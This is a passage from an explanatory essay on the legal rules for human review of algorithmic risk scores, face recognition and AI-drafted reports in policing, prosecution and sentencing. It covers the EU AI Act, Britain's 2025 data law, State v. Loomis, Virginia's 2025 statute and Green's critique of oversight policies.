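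If Spain's VioGén software rates a woman's case high risk, no officer may lower the level, so human review cannot help the man police must then watch more closely. He could argue that review is not real human intervention if it can change the result only to his disadvantage. The ministry could reply that officers chose the answers that the score is based on, and that a judge must approve anything as serious as a tracking device.

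### Which systems the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act works more like a product safety law. It imposes duties on providers, who develop a system, and on deployers, such as the police force that uses it. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk uses. *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists these uses, which include police tools that estimate someone's risk of offending or becoming a victim, evaluate the reliability of evidence, or profile people during an investigation or prosecution. It also covers systems that help a judicial authority interpret facts and apply the law to them.

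Recommending a charge is not on the list of high-risk uses. A program that drafted charges would still be high-risk if it also evaluated the evidence or profiled the suspect. It might also qualify as a tool for a judicial authority, but whether prosecutors count as judicial authorities may depend on the country.

The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* describes domestic violence risk scores as a classic high-risk case, and includes scores that police calculate when they process detained young suspects. Its other examples suggest that the Act's high-risk rules would apply to only part of a system like Shanghai's. The rules cover software that assesses a witness's credibility from the consistency of their statements, but not software that only checks whether a probation officer has filled in every field of a risk form. These classifications may still change, because the Commission's guidelines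 on them were only a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, because it does not count this as AI. The exclusion would almost certainly have covered the Dutch points program. It may also cover VioGén, because its formula is fixed and the 2025 rules exclude machine learning. An agency could therefore avoid the Act's oversight duties by choosing a cruder tool, even though an officer can defer to a points table as easily as to a neural network.

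The Act also bans some crime prediction. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only when someone markets or uses a system that assesses the risk that a person will commit a crime, and the system does so solely from profiling or personality traits. Mondaq's *Prohibited AI Practices* describes the main exception, for tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. Police could not use software that labelled a man a likely burglar from his age and address alone, but they could use a tool that helped them assess his involvement in a burglary after they had found his fingerprints at the scene.

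The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that about a year after the ban took effect, no regulator had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions. This may be because agencies comply, or because the word "solely" exempts nearly every tool they would want to use from the ban.

### What the AI Act requires of reviewers

*Article 14* of the Act (European Commission) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and override it. Providers must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

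Neither article requires reasons for overriding the system or for following it, and neither expressly stops a police force from demanding reasons only for overrides, since Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and activities. A force could argue that its officers have full power to disagree with the machine, even if each disagreement takes an hour of paperwork.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require only awareness of automation bias instead of regulating the bias itself. They argue that the focus on providers neglects causes in a system's design and in the workplace. Skitka's experiments give some support to the awareness rule, since training about automation bias reduced one kind of error. But an overworked prosecutor may understand the bias and still not have time to check the machine's recommendation.

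Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a face in a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the rule does not apply in policing, migration or border control if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match is most likely to lead to detention in these settings. Detroit's settlement has no such exception to its requirement for two examiners and a supervisor.

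Article 26 may offer better protection because its corroboration rule bars police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a face recognition match from recorded images. In a targeted search for a suspect, police also need authorisation from a judge or a similarly independent authority within 48 hours. They do not need it for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. Robert Williams's case in Detroit began with a search of that kind, so under Article 26 his protection would have depended mainly on the corroboration rule.

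The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems in policing and justice to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### Meaningful involvement and fettering in Britain

Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions by police in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Previously, police could not let a machine alone make a significant decision unless the law required or authorised it. Since February 2026 that restriction has covered only decisions based on sensitive data, such as race or health. For other significant decisions, a force can rely on the machine alone if the force informs the person affected, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human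 intervention. The force may skip these steps for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Police must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act does not require a reviewer to give reasons for overriding or following the machine. It also ended the duty of police to log their justification for looking up or disclosing personal data.

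The Act's safeguards do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. If a sergeant reads the file carefully and agrees with a score, the suspect has no right under these rules to contest the decision. That makes sense when the sergeant has thought about the case, but it also gives a police force a reason to describe a thirty-second glance as meaningful involvement.

Older principles of public law may protect the suspect better. An official given a discretion by Parliament may not fetter it, for instance by applying a policy blindly, or delegate it without permission. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) argues that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches these rules. It may amount to fettering if the agency built the tool, and to improper delegation if a software company did. The House of Lords similarly held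 in *O'Hara* (1996) that an arresting officer must personally have reasonable grounds for suspicion and cannot rely merely on a superior's order. A computer's order is presumably not enough either, though the officer may use the facts behind it.

The argument is largely untested. Zerilli and colleagues looked at six other countries, including France, Australia and the United States, and found that automation bias had not become a major legal concern in any of them, though they expect more litigation. A claim would also be hard to prove, because a suspect who says that an officer fettered her discretion has to show that the officer did not think for herself. If officers had to explain only their overrides, which clearly show independent thought, the file would contain no reasons for the decisions where an officer may simply have followed the machine.

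The rule against fettering discretion can also conflict with the best use of a machine. Zerilli and colleagues advise agencies to effectively bar people from interfering with software's output on any part of a task where the software clearly outperforms them. If that part includes a judgment that Parliament gave to an official, the agency would need Parliament's permission to follow the advice.

### Wisconsin's warnings and Virginia's missing reasons

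*State v. Loomis* (2016), the leading American case, concerns sentencing rather than arrest or charging. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not examine how the tool worked. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence but limited how judges could use such scores.

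Any report that gives a judge a COMPAS score must now warn in writing that the developer refuses to disclose how it weighs the factors, that no study has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that research suggests it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The report must also warn that such tools need constant monitoring and that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing. Zerilli and colleagues note early evidence from simulated trials that telling judges about a tool's low accuracy may counteract some automation bias. But a warning printed in every report may become as easy to ignore as the word "Verify" in Skitka's flight simulator.

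The court also required a judge who uses the score to identify other factors that independently support the sentence. A judge does not have to explain ignoring the score. This is the opposite of a duty to explain overrides, which puts pressure on judges to follow the score. However, a judge can nearly always cite the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record, so the court's requirement will rarely stop anyone from following a score. It may do more good by giving an appeal court something to review.

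In 2025 Virginia considered a more balanced rule and dropped it. Delegate Cliff Hayes told WVTF that he introduced his bill to prevent over-reliance on AI (*State legislators wrestled with AI this session*, 2025). The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) is the original text. The bill database VPAP (2025) summarises the version the House passed, and the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) contains the final law, in the code since July 2025.

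| Version | Role of the tool | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced | A qualified person must review and approve its output before anyone uses it | For accepting, modifying or rejecting the output |
| As passed by the House | It may inform a decision but not be its sole basis | None in the summary |
| As enacted | A person must make the decision, and parties may raise any objection the law permits | None |

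The original bill would have made following a recommendation about as much work as overriding it. According to Riley's 2024 study, Virginia's pretrial officers still had to justify formal overrides of their bail tool to the court in writing. The legislature left that duty in place without requiring the officers to justify following the tool.

The enacted law covers pretrial detention, prosecution and sentencing, among other decisions, but does not mention arrest. Like the Chinese opinion that AI output is for reference only, it protects an official's power to disagree with a machine but gives her no reason to use that power. It also creates no right to see a score, so a defendant may challenge a recommendation but has to find out about it some other way.

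Other recent state laws cover the police reports that prosecutors rely on. Since January 2026, California has required officers to disclose when a report was written with AI and to sign that they have reviewed its contents. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, and record who used the tool and which footage it processed. Utah passed a simpler law in 2025, requiring a disclaimer and a certificate of review. California's officers do not have to explain their edits, but a lawyer who obtains both versions could see what the officer changed.

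### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Laws like these rest on the assumption that officials can catch a machine's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world and concluded that this assumption is mostly false. Some of the policies restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasise the official's discretion, and the strictest require meaningful human input. Green reads the vast majority of the research as suggesting that people cannot reliably do any of the jobs these policies give them.

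Green's second criticism is that if a reviewer cannot catch the mistakes, requiring one makes a faulty tool look safe. The agency gets permission to use the tool, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the officer who approved the result. Green calls this a regulatory loophole. The British Act could allow it, because a reviewer's involvement exempts a police force from the safeguards for automated decisions.

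The evidence on the first point is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County and the judge in Dane County both corrected some of their tools' mistakes. But Green does not need to show that reviewers always fail, because a legislature that relies on them as the main safeguard should know that they usually succeed. Nobody has shown this for most of the tools that police and prosecutors use.

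He would let governments use algorithms, but does not want machines to decide alone. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that the proposed form of oversight works. It would then have to publish the justification, and could not use the tool until it had passed a democratic review. Spain's interior ministry, which turned down an outside audit of VioGén, would have had to justify the system this way before launching it.

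Agencies change their tools, so initial approval would not be enough. ICE, for example, revised its risk assessment until the tool could no longer recommend release. Under Green's scheme, such a change should need fresh approval. A democratic body could still approve a harsh tool, since people accused of crimes have few votes and few allies in the legislature. But someone would at least have to defend the cut-off in public, which neither an officer's written reasons nor a low override rate requires.

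### The right to a hearing

One reply to Green is that human review does not have to raise average accuracy to be worth having. A person facing detention is entitled to put his case to someone with the power to release him. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Judges hear them all and release 30 of the 100, along with 40 people the tool was right about. Wrong decisions have risen from 100 to 110, but few people would conclude that the state should have denied them all a hearing.

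Reuben Binns has argued that individual justice, which means judging each case on its own merits, requires human judgment. Green accepts this for decisions that involve ethics and context, but also cites Aziz Huq's doubts about a general right to a human decision. Binns's argument and Huq's doubts are compatible if the defendant's hearing serves a different purpose from the review of the tool. An agency should not use a bad algorithm just because a judge will hear the defendant afterwards, and the defendant still has a right to be heard even if the algorithm is good.

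The reply also sets a higher standard than most of these laws. A judge who decided from the score before the defendant spoke would satisfy Virginia's statute but would not have given him a fair hearing. In Kentucky's bail calls, a person made every decision without the defendant on the line.

### What a defendant can obtain

Suppose a court in an EU country detains a man before trial partly because a risk tool rated him likely to offend again. A 2012 EU directive entitles him to the documents he needs to challenge his detention, so he should be able to get the score. His lawyer can then look for factual mistakes, such as a conviction that belongs to another man with the same name. The weights behind the score are harder to get if a company claims them as a trade secret.

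Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to a clear explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. It does not expressly require the deployer to explain why an official followed or overrode the system's output, and national law can make exceptions to the right. The right adds most in policing, because the Law Enforcement Directive lets people ask for their data but not for the logic behind an automated decision.

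It is less clear when he can use this right. *Article 86*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a start date of 2 August 2026, which the July amendments did not change. But the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply to these uses until December 2027, so an agency could argue that it does not have to explain anything before then.

The defendant has even less chance of getting the logs. Deployers must generally keep them for at least six months, but the AI Act gives him no right to see them. If the court detained him in January and his trial opened in September, the police might already have lawfully deleted them. Police must also note in the case file each time they use face recognition on recorded images, and that note should last longer than the logs. Here too, the Act lets regulators ask for the record, but the defendant has to rely on his country's rules of criminal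 procedure to get it.

In England and Wales, prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably be expected to help the defence or weaken the prosecution. This would include a score that contradicted their case, but a defence lawyer may not know to ask for it. A court must give reasons for refusing bail, but a police officer who follows a gravity score when charging a teenager has no similar duty to explain why.

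American defendants' rights to examine these tools depend heavily on the state. Loomis could see his scores and check the answers behind them, but not how those answers were weighted. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI Across the Criminal Justice System*, argues that such secrecy is incompatible with a system in which each side tests the other's evidence, and cites a 2019 Idaho law as an alternative. The law lets defendants review the calculations and data behind their own pretrial risk scores, and bars developers from claiming trade secrets to block access in a criminal case. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the face recognition search that had led police to him.

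A charging recommendation is harder for a defendant to challenge than a bail score or a face match. MacKenzie distinguishes tools that produce leads from tools that produce evidence, and only the evidence has to pass a court's tests of scientific reliability. A language model's memo recommending charges would stay in the prosecutor's office, probably as protected work product. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant who suspects racial bias must make a credible showing that prosecutors did not prosecute similar people of another race before she can demand the prosecutors' records. She can still contest the evidence at trial, but most American defendants plead guilty instead.
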